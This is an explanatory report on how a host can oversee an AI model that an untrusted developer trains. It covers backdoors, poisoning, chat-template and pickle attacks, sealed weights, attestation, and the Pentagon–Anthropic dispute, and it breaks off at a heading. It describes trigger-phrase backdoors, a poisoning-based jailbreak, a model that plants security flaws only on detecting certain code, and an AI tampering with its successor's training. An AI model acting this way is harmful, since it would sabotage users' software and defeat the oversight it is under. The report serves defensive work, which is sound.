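# Overseeing an AI model that a trusted host runs but an untrusted developer controls

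## Who holds what when one party trains a model and another runs it?

Some organizations run an AI model on their own machines while the company that trained it continues to produce every new version. The company is the developer, and the organization is the host. This arrangement becomes an oversight problem when the host does not trust the developer, because the host controls the computers but had no part in making the model that runs on them.

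### Weights, updates and backdoors

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and ordinary software that does arithmetic with them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the open release of models, defines weights as the "fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour". A developer sets them by training, in which a program works through enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's predictions improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason a host seldom trains its own model.

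Inference is the use of the finished model. The software passes input text through the weights to produce output text, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to a particular task.

A reviewer can read the instructions a programmer writes for conventional software, but a model's weights contain no readable instructions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study of sabotage and hidden behavior in AI systems, point out that security tools can flag a modified line of code, whereas tampered training data disappears into the model's learned behavior.

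A snapshot is a version of a model whose weights no longer change. Snapshots are easily confused with product names, but a developer can change the model behind a name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) compared what nine developers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes to their models. They found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months while replacing the model behind it through ten documented releases.

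An update is a new snapshot that the developer offers to replace the one in use. It may be a lightly fine-tuned copy or an entirely new model. In a lawsuit between the developer Anthropic and the Pentagon, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic cannot patch its Claude models the way a software company patches a program. Anthropic has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one.

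A backdoor is hidden behavior planted in a model during training that appears only under a secret condition, the trigger. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned a small model to write code and taught many copies a hidden rule. Their code contacted the correct address, billing.northwind.test, unless the prompt contained a certain phrase, in which case it contacted billing.northwind.invalid. In a real product, a redirection like this could leak data or load content chosen by the attacker, and a tester who does not know the phrase will see it only by luck.

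A change of address can also be legitimate, such as when a customer requests one because its systems are moving to a new internal domain. Bulut therefore gives the reviewer a short brief on what the update should change, and the reviewer looks for anything security-relevant that the brief does not cover.

### Three ways to divide control

The same model can reach the same customer under different divisions of control, and knowing who bills the customer reveals little about who runs the model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Claude in two ways. With Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the machines that run the model and processes the prompts. With the newer service, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes, AWS handles login, access control and billing. Despite the "on AWS" in the name, Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts, and parts of the service "may move under the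 hood without notice". When AWS launched the service in May, it said that customer data leaves its security boundary (AWS, 2026).

When the host runs the model itself, the developer loses most of its access to the model and control over it. The court found no dispute that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model, or see the prompts, once the model is in service on Pentagon systems. The host may still be unable to read the weights, depending on the contract and on encryption. If it can read them, it can copy the file, compare it with earlier versions and analyze it with any tool. It could also fine-tune its copy, though it would then be taking over part of the developer's job. A host that runs the model and leaves all training to the developer has inference-only custody.

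Developers have a commercial reason to refuse to share readable weights, since anyone who can read the file can also copy an expensive product. Sealed weights are a compromise, and the chip maker NVIDIA proposes a design in which the developer keeps exclusive control of them even on the customer's premises. The file arrives encrypted and becomes readable only inside a protected environment that has supplied attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about the software running there. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the host can still power off the machines, block the network or refuse to launch the model. But the developer sets the conditions for releasing the decryption key, so the host cannot start the model alone.

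| | Developer runs the model; host only forwards requests | Host runs readable weights | Host runs sealed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights? | Developer | Developer and host | Developer; on the host's machines they are readable only inside the protected environment |
| Who can change them? | Developer, at any time | Developer writes the updates and host decides whether to install them; host could also alter its own copy | Developer writes the updates; host can refuse them but cannot edit the weights |
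| Who sees the prompts? | Developer, and host if the requests pass through its systems | Host; developer only if host shares them | Host, before they enter the protected environment; developer only if something lets them out |
| Who can cut the network? | Host can cut its own link; only developer can isolate the model | Host | Host |
| Who can switch the model off? | Developer; host can only stop sending requests | Host | Host; developer's key policy governs whether the model can start again |

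A party that only forwards requests to the developer hardly counts as a host, because the developer could swap the model between requests and the forwarding party would have no fixed model to examine.

Sealing protects the developer's property from the host but does much less to protect the host from the developer. NVIDIA lists malicious software supplied by the model provider among the dangers that the design does not cover. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* also starts from the need for secrecy. It distinguishes a model owner, a data owner and a service provider. The two owners want their secrets kept without having to trust anyone else, and the service provider wants to assure them that it cannot see those secrets. An organization that runs a model in its own cloud is both data owner and service provider. If it distrusts the developer, secrecy is only part of its worry, because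 the model can write bad code even if it never sends any data back to the developer.

### Four reasons for distrust

A developer that means harm is the hardest case. It knows the trigger, writes the documentation and may know how the host tests the model. It could falsify its training records and safety reports, so the host has to rely on what it can examine or block for itself. Bulut allows for a supplier that is itself the attacker. The whole company need not be involved. Banerjee and Aarne single out chief executives and technical heads, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

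A developer under pressure from a foreign government may have no ill intent and a long record of good conduct. That record is weak evidence of how it will behave now, because it predates the pressure. The host also needs some nontechnical information, including who owns the company, where its key staff work, and which state can give it orders that it is not allowed to disclose. The host has a reason to examine every update as carefully as the first, since any update could be the first one written under orders.

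Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely attackers, but they mostly have in mind states that break into American developers or recruit their employees. A government can also pressure developers in its own country. In February 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without usage restrictions. This was an open demand about terms of use, which is very different from a secret order to plant a backdoor, but it shows that a state can threaten to compel a developer.

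A state attacker would probably want a narrow target. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that adds security flaws only when it detects signs of American software, such as naming styles used only by federal contractors. The attacker could also require a second trigger, such as a particular company's name, so that the flaws do not appear in the developer's own tests.

Outsiders or employees can also tamper with an honest developer's model training. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. An attacker may need little material. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

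Here the developer is an ally. It has every reason to open its data records and access logs, and searching them could identify the culprit. Its assurance that the model contains no backdoor will be sincere, but it is very weak evidence because the developer may not know about one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a malicious employee who adds a backdoor to the training set and removes the poisoned examples once training has ended. An inspector who arrives afterwards would find clean data, so someone has to record the data during training.

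Finally, an honest developer may train a model that learns something nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the increase to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which it had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of all answers but two thirds of the goblin mentions, and the habit also spread to answers without it. OpenAI then removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the habit returned in that model.

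Nobody is trying to hide this kind of fault, so broad, fairly ordinary checks are useful. The host can count what the model does across real traffic, compare versions, listen to complaints, and tell the developer, who wants to know. The fault may still be hard to notice. Users remarked on the goblins because they were odd, but a mild preference for an outdated encryption library would attract far fewer comments.

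The four cases can overlap. Banerjee and Aarne also list misaligned AI systems, those with goals their developers did not intend, among the possible attackers. Developers use their models to write code and assist with research, so a misaligned model could tamper with its successor's training even if no person meant harm. A host usually cannot tell from a single incident which case it faces, because a line of code that sends data to the wrong address looks the same whether a spy, a disgruntled employee or a quirk of training put it there.

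### A coding assistant in a public agency's cloud

Suppose a public agency runs a coding assistant in its own cloud. Programmers and automated tools send it 10 million requests a day. An outside developer, which the agency does not trust, trained the model and delivers a new version every month, each with a brief describing the intended changes. The agency can refuse a version, but it has no say in how the developer makes the next one.

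The agency and its numbers are invented, but the setting is realistic. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the court order describes how cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before they approve it for use. In a survey that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

At this scale, a fault that appears once in a million requests would occur about ten times a day. If the agency's staff read 1,000 random answers a day, they would see the fault on average once in 1,000 days, and by then the developer would have delivered more than thirty new versions. Withdrawing a bad version would not remove the code it wrote, which would already be part of other systems.

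### What the agency needs to know

How much can the agency learn about this model, and how much can it prevent, if it controls every machine but not the training? The question has three parts.

Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one in its published safety evaluation. They did find one hosting company, Replicate, that identifies each model version by a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. An agency that holds the weights can compute such a hash itself.

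The agency can learn what the model does by sending it test requests and watching its answers in daily use. Tests alone can mislead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

Bulut notes that a model's weights determine its response to every input, but tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. The agency may know exactly which file it is running and have months of good answers on record, and still not know how the assistant will respond to a request containing a phrase that no one has sent before.

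## What does running the model let the host control?

Running a model does not change its weights, so the assistant the agency runs today will be the same model next month unless someone edits or replaces the weights file. On the agency's own machines, only the agency can do that. The agency also controls everything the model needs to run, from the electricity to the text of each request, which gives it several ways to limit an untrusted developer.

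### Freezing, isolating and stopping the model

The agency can start by keeping the snapshot fixed. It stores the delivered files where nobody can overwrite them and computes a cryptographic hash of each one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The agency keeps the list of hashes on a separate machine and checks the files against it whenever it loads the model. This prevents anyone from replacing the files unnoticed, and it also detects when an administrator loads last month's version by mistake.

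But a hash identifies a model file without showing how the model will behave. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted triggered behavior in finished models by altering a small part of their weights. Ordinary checks on a file's origin do not cover this risk. If the developer plants a backdoor before delivery, the agency will freeze it along with the rest of the model, and the hash will still match every morning.

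The agency can also cut the network connection between the model and the developer, because every message between them has to pass through software and cables that the agency controls. The developer then cannot collect prompts, send commands or shut the model down. A trigger can still reach the model without a connection, in a document that a programmer pastes into a request or in the name of a software library. The assistant's code also leaves the isolated machines, because the agency wants to use it. The redirected web address in Bulut's experiment would do its harm later, on whatever server ran the finished program.

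The host can limit what the model does directly by controlling its inputs and tools. A model cannot open a file or send a message by itself. It has to request a tool, such as a file search or a command line, and the host's software either carries out the request or refuses it. The agency could let the assistant read one code repository and propose changes to it, while withholding passwords and permission to publish anything. It could also keep outside material out of the prompts, since a third party might use that material to deliver a trigger. But it cannot keep out its own code, because the assistant works on that code, and the backdoor that Banerjee and Aarne imagine reacts to naming styles in such code.

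Logging helps mainly after something has gone wrong. The agency could record every prompt, answer and tool request, along with the hash of the model snapshot in use. If someone then discovers a trigger in June, staff can search the spring's prompts for it and find the affected programs. At 10 million requests a day, 90 days of logs would hold 900 million records. The logs would be worth stealing because they would contain much of the agency's source code.

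Rolling back lets the agency undo a bad update. It requires the previous snapshot, all the files that came with it, and a rehearsed procedure for switching. If the backdoor has been there since the first delivery, the old version has it too. Switching the model off works against any version, but an agency whose programmers cannot work without the assistant will hesitate to do so, so it needs a second model or a tolerable way of working without one.

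An agency that uses all these powers faces little risk of the model being shut down remotely or replaced without its knowledge, and it can limit the damage from many other faults. However, these powers do not change the weights it received.

### How Amazon Bedrock separates developers from their models

Large cloud companies already host other companies' models in this way. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon Bedrock keeps a dedicated deployment account for each developer, where it runs that developer's models. The developer has no access to the account, and requests to the model stay within the AWS network. Because AWS is the host, a public agency that rents the service has to rely on AWS to use a host's powers on its behalf.

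The rules about data have changed more than the rules about access. In mid-2026, AWS's *Data retention* page said customers could use two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, only if they let AWS share their prompts and the answers with Anthropic for up to 30 days. The page now calls that sharing a legacy option with no effect. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS itself now keeps the traffic for up to 30 days. Its staff may review whatever an automated filter flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, although some eligible customers are exempt until the end of 2026. But the support article about deployment accounts promises that no human has access to customers' data, so a customer has to check which rule covers its model.

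A customer can forbid all data retention across its organization, but AWS then blocks the models that require it. Anthropic could therefore still receive prompts as a condition of service, even though it could not enter the deployment account. An agency with its own machines can refuse such a condition by keeping them disconnected from outside networks.

### What else arrives with the weights

The developer usually delivers several files besides the weights. Some of them are programs, which can give the developer back the powers it loses when the host runs the model.

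Even opening a file of weights can run malicious code on the host's machine. Pickle, a common Python format for saving data, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call almost any function, including one that runs system commands. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 45% of the popular model collections on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, contain pickle files. Researchers have found malicious pickle files there that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the machine. Such an attack would be worse for the agency than a bad answer from the assistant, because the code could falsify the hashes and logs that the host's other powers depend on.

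A newer format, safetensors, stores only the weight values, so it cannot hold such instructions. An agency that pays for a model can make this format a condition of delivery. Scanning pickle files is a poor substitute, as Kellas and colleagues built two malicious files that got past two leading scanners. A restricted loader, which permits only a short list of functions, is safer. But in 15% of the pickle-only collections they sampled, the standard one failed to open at least one file, and some software libraries turn it off for that reason. Their own tool analyzes a library's code to determine which functions a harmless model would need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded about 80% of the 252 harmless ones.

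The chat template is a less obvious hazard. It arranges a conversation into the format the model learned in training, marking who wrote what. Most templates are small programs that run on every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to such programs without changing the model's weights. When a user's message contained a chosen phrase, the added lines inserted a hidden instruction ahead of the host's own. Across eighteen models, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on requests with the phrase and showed no measurable decline on requests without it. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered templates.

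Running the template in a sandbox does not solve this, because a sandbox limits what a program can do to the machine, and the template does its damage through the instructions it gives the model. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing a template line by line with the developer's official one, which works when an attacker has tampered with an honest developer's model and republished it. Here the agency distrusts the developer itself, so it cannot rely on the official template as a reference. But a template is readable text, at most a few hundred lines long, so the agency can write its own, or read the developer's and reject any line it cannot explain. It should be especially wary of encoded text, which can hide a trigger phrase from an automated scanner. For later updates, it only has to review the lines that changed.

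The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and uses a table to replace each piece with a number. If someone alters the table, the model receives different input for the same words, but the hash of the weights does not change. Settings files can also matter because they control things like how random the answers are. The agency therefore needs to hash the whole delivery and record its own settings and software versions.

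The agency should also run the model with inference software from a source other than the developer, and load each new delivery first on a machine with no network connection and no secrets. This is harder when a model has a new design that existing software cannot run. The developer will then supply new code, which the agency has to review like any other program from a supplier it distrusts. If the agency succeeds, it has confined the developer's influence to the model's weights. Fogel and colleagues mention that attackers can hide conventional malware in the last digits of the weights, but such malware stays inert unless other software extracts and runs it.

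### How sealed weights work

All of this is easier when the agency can open the files, which many developers will not allow. Google offers its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centers, and NVIDIA credits the protective features of its chips with making that possible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for such arrangements, which works roughly as follows:

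1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the decryption key in a key service, a program that releases it only under set conditions. The agency receives a file that it can store and copy but cannot read.
2. The agency starts a protected environment on its machine. The processor encrypts this environment's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so neither the operating system nor an administrator can read it, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains. Large models run on graphics chips, so the protection has to cover those chips and the link to them.
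3. The hardware computes hashes of the software that started in the environment and signs them. This signed report is the attestation. It includes a fresh challenge from whoever asked for it, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new, a point that *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those the developer has approved. If they match, it sends the decryption key, itself encrypted so that only this environment can read it.
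5. The software in the environment decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the model can start answering requests.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes two checks of the environment, one by the developer before releasing the key and one by the user before sending any data.

The agency can keep its logs. In one version of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the host receives prompts in readable form, passes them into the protected environment, and gets readable answers back. In the other version, prompts stay encrypted until they reach the environment, so the host cannot read them. That version suits a company renting machines from a cloud provider it distrusts, but an agency that owns the machines and wants to monitor the model should choose the first.

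Sealing weakens some of the host's other powers. The developer can impose a delayed shutdown by withholding the key at the next restart. The host also needs a key to roll back to an earlier version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to withdraw key access from retired environments, because a thief could exploit an old version with a known flaw. This is sensible, but it could leave the agency unable to return to the last version it trusted. The agency could ask for an independent body to control the key service, under a contract that guarantees access to older versions. NVIDIA's design already treats the "key-release authority" as a separate role.

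The request for the key also needs a communication channel, whose contents the agency cannot read. To prevent the software from sending prompts to the developer, the agency can open the channel only at startup, before the environment has received any prompts, and close it once the key has arrived. The developer could still send in something besides the key, so the agency also needs to know exactly what the software does with the reply.

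### What attestation proves

Attestation proves that hardware of a known type started software with a particular hash, in a particular configuration, but it does not automatically identify the model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the software that loads the weights can serve many models, and the weights arrive after it has started. A report on that software alone could therefore stay the same when the model changes.

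To identify the model, the software inside the environment has to hash the decrypted weights and include the hash in a signed report. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that does this. Whenever someone loads the model for use, the prototype also compares the hash with the one from an earlier test and stops if they differ. Such a system lets the agency confirm that it is running a fixed snapshot without reading the weights. Hashing the encrypted file is less informative, because encrypting the same weights with a new key produces a different file.

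Even a complete attestation report cannot show that the model is harmless. If the developer trained a backdoor into the weights, the report will correctly confirm that the backdoored file is running.

The software needs scrutiny too, because its hash is useful only to someone who knows what the software does. NVIDIA makes the model provider responsible for the contents of the software image, but here the provider is the party the agency distrusts. NVIDIA considers unrestricted source-code review unnecessary in most deployments, but says high-assurance ones may need it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone involved to be able to audit the source code. They also recommend reproducible builds, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that it gets an identical program. Without this check, the developer could show the agency harmless source code and deliver a program built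 from different code.

A careful agency would ask for both, and would want the readable software to include the chat template and tokenizer. Schnabl and colleagues note that the model's code can be public while only the weights stay secret. If a developer insists on sealing the template as well, the agency cannot read it to detect the attack that Fogel and colleagues demonstrated.

Both sides still have to trust the chip makers. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes a commercial service of this kind, lists what customers rely on: the processor and graphics chip, their built-in software, Intel's attestation service, and an open-source build process. Some of the low-level software from the hardware and cloud companies is closed, so customers cannot inspect it. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the virtual machine inside the protected environment has full control of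 the graphics chip, so an attacker who takes over the virtual machine also defeats the protection on the chip.

Physical access is a bigger problem for the developer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker inserts a small device between a computer's memory and its socket. Current chips encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted output, and both attacks exploit this to extract secrets. A guarded data center keeps strangers from installing such a device, but here the host owns the data center. The developer must therefore trust the host not to open and attack its own machines, and will probably want a contract and inspections as well as encryption.

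### Examining weights that the host cannot read

Sealing also prevents the host from analyzing the weights for backdoors or comparing them directly with the previous version. NVIDIA's list of responsibilities explicitly excludes the customer from "model internals", the weights, and the keys. Several proposals are meant to restore part of what the host loses.

The most developed of them runs tests that both sides have agreed on inside the protected environment. In 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. A small public model, GPT-2, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. A researcher wrote the test program using dummy versions of both. Each side then reviewed and signed the program, the environment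 ran it on the real files, and only the researcher received the result. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing.

Two years later, the partners were using real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the auditing group AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute. The testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the project's technical report, explains that hiding the prompts from the developer keeps a test useful for longer. Hiding them matters even more if the developer is hostile, because it could train its next model to pass the test.

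The agency, though, mostly does not have the problem these experiments solve, because it runs the model on its own machines and can send it any secret test, sealed or not, without telling the developer. But it cannot see inside the model. Agreed tests would help if the agency wanted to rely on another body's results. For example, a national safety institute could test the model once, and a system like Schnabl and colleagues' would let the agency confirm that it had received the same weights. Their prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost about 22 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip, but they expect that ratio to fall to about five with suitable chips. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, used such chips for a related system, which attests how someone evaluated or fine-tuned a model without revealing it, and measured less than 11% overhead for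 common operations. However, they assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware.

Another possible addition is an internal probe, a program that examines a model's weights or the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that internal access allows the most accurate evaluations but carries the greatest risk, because an outsider can use those numbers to reconstruct parts of the model. A compromise is to run the probe inside the sealed environment and release only its verdict. A model with 13 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 208 billion bits, while a yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to refuse a few such verdicts, although even one could reveal a valuable design detail.

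Someone still has to approve the probe, because a badly written or malicious one could leak the weights. If the developer approves it, as in the 2024 trial, the developer learns what the agency is looking for and can prepare the next update accordingly. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor shares its test program only with a regulator, not the developer. The program runs in a sandbox and returns a single overall result. This design is much better for the agency, but the developer has to trust the regulator's review to protect the weights, its most valuable property.

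Fixed programs also make it hard to investigate, because an analyst who gets an odd result will want to ask questions that nobody could have listed beforehand, and each may need another round of approval. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting an AI auditor in the protected environment, where it could follow up on what it finds while keeping the material secret. For now, this auditor uses outside AI services, so their operators must be trusted too. Human inspectors are an older option. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "clean rooms", isolated places for examining sensitive information, and "clean teams", people who may see secrets but take no part in their organization's competitive decisions.

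| Way of examining a sealed model | What the agency learns | What the agency must trust | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency sends its own secret tests | Answers to the inputs it chose | Hardware and loading software | Agency will not attack the hardware |
| Developer approves a test or probe | The result the two sides agreed to release | Also that the developer did not prepare the model for it | Its own review of the program |
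| Regulator approves a secret test or probe | One overall result, tied to the model's hash | Also the auditor and the regulator | The regulator's review |
| AI auditor investigates inside the environment | The auditor's findings | Also the auditing model and its operator | Limits on what the auditor may report |
| Inspectors read the weights in a clean room | The inspectors' findings | The inspectors, and proof that they saw the same file | The inspectors and the room's security |

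Of these, the clean room comes closest to giving the agency readable weights, because skilled inspectors can try any analysis they think of. Inspections would have to keep up with the updates, which in the example means one every month. Each time, the inspectors must hash the weights they examined so that the agency can compare the hash with the attestation from its own machines. Otherwise, the developer could show the inspectors one model and deliver another.

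## Is a frozen model enough? The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A host that freezes its model, disconnects it and checks the hashes has firm control over the version it is running, but it will eventually want a newer one. Whether this control is enough became a legal question in the United States in 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon and its contractors were the host, and Anthropic was the developer that the Pentagon said it could not trust. Two courts examined the arrangement and reached different results. Nobody has shown that Anthropic ever tampered with a model, and whether it deserved the distrust was in dispute. But the case has produced the fullest public account of what a host in this position controls.

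### Two forbidden uses

Since March 2025 the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers. Anthropic delivered each model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that watch for harmful use and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

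Anthropic could therefore influence the Pentagon's use of Claude only through training and its contract terms. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. For a long time, nobody objected to this arrangement. With the restrictions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

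That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Hegseth set a deadline of February 27, 2026, and Anthropic refused the day before. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

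### From a live shutdown to a poisoned update

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the government's technical reasons in a four-page memo. He mainly feared that Anthropic would disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of hidden biases or backdoors.

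A developer needs some connection to a running model to switch it off, and Anthropic had none. Its chief science officer and its head of public sector business said so in written declarations. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could switch the model off. Drift, as Michael described it, also requires someone to change the weights of the deployed model, which Anthropic could not do.

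By July, the government's technical argument was entirely about later versions of the model. Its lawyers said that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it, so that it followed the company's moral and policy judgments whatever the contract allowed. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, described this as the risk that Anthropic would "poison" its models. Michael's memo had already mentioned unapproved changes by the supplier, but in March this was a secondary point.

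This second fear is much harder to address. The Pentagon could deal with a remote shutdown by cutting a cable, but a poisoned version would arrive in a delivery the Pentagon had requested.

The Pentagon gave its units up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a timetable that fits the later fear better. Six more months of use would be a strange risk if the software might shut down during an operation, but a reasonable one if the model is safe as long as nobody replaces it. The timetable may also simply reflect that a very large organization cannot quickly remove a tool from all its systems.

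### What the district court found undisputed

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The undisputed facts already described, chiefly that Anthropic cannot reach a model in service, come from her order.

According to the order, testers at the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new model before it is approved. They send it prompts that imitate the work it will do and compare its behavior with that of baseline models and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, although it responds to feedback and requests. The Pentagon had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and did not claim to have found any.

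The description is "undisputed" only in the sense that Anthropic gave it in its declarations and the government submitted nothing to contradict it. That is fairly good evidence about access, because the Pentagon and its contractors run the machines and could have pointed to a remote connection if there was one. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the tests. Anthropic maintained that they would be sufficient to find a vulnerability it had introduced, but as the supplier it had an interest in saying so, and the government's failure to contest the claim doesn't show how much the tests catch. Lawfare's Roger Parloff, who reported on the July hearing, notes that both sides agreed the judge could decide on the written record. There was therefore no trial at which an expert might have had to say how often the testers miss something.

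Judge Lin did not need that figure to conclude that a worry about later models was not an emergency and could not justify punishing Anthropic before giving it a chance to respond. She reasoned that the Pentagon decides when a later model goes into service. Her reasoning also works in practice for any host, because the host can delay a suspicious update and keep using the old version.

She also thought the worry applied to far too many companies. Many suppliers of defense software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. Its evidence was mostly that the company had publicly criticized the Pentagon and that an Anthropic executive had asked about a military use of Claude. The district court concluded that the government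 had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

### "Trapped in amber"

Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, and challenges to that one go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

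The majority started from the restrictions that Anthropic openly says it trains into Claude. Anthropic trains the model to refuse tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. The majority noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The California order describes one such incident in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It adds that the CDC was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

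The other main piece of evidence was the executive's question about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. In the majority's view, the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Judge Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

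Anthropic also argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports the majority's reply that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority could therefore accept all of Judge Lin's findings on access to a running model and still see a risk in the next version.

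A frozen model stays the same while the world around it changes. Suppose the agency with the coding assistant stops taking updates in January. In April its programmers adopt a new software library that was not in the assistant's training data. In June researchers find a serious flaw in an encryption function, but the assistant keeps recommending that function. If outsiders discover a prompt that gets past the model's restrictions, it will keep working as long as the agency runs this version.

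The agency can repair some of this without changing the weights. It can put the new library's documentation into the prompts, scan the assistant's code for functions with known flaws, and block the troublesome prompt. But it cannot make the old model as capable as a new one. That gap may be tolerable for years in an office that writes payroll software, but it could become dangerous much sooner for a military whose opponents are using newer models.

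Government agencies seem to want the newest model even from a supplier that the government has publicly denounced. In April 2026, a month after the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The district court took such dealings as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage.

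The amber argument proves that a host must eventually replace its model, but the host can still skip versions. If the agency took two of the developer's twelve versions a year, it could spend six months examining each, although each would contain more changes. How long a host can wait depends on its work, and neither court gave a figure for the Pentagon.

A host can also change developers. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as accepting that Hegseth chose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. In February he had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. If that is true, switching would reduce the risk of an open refusal. It would protect much less against a spy, a poisoned data set or an accident of training, because the new supplier's model is also a black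 box.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

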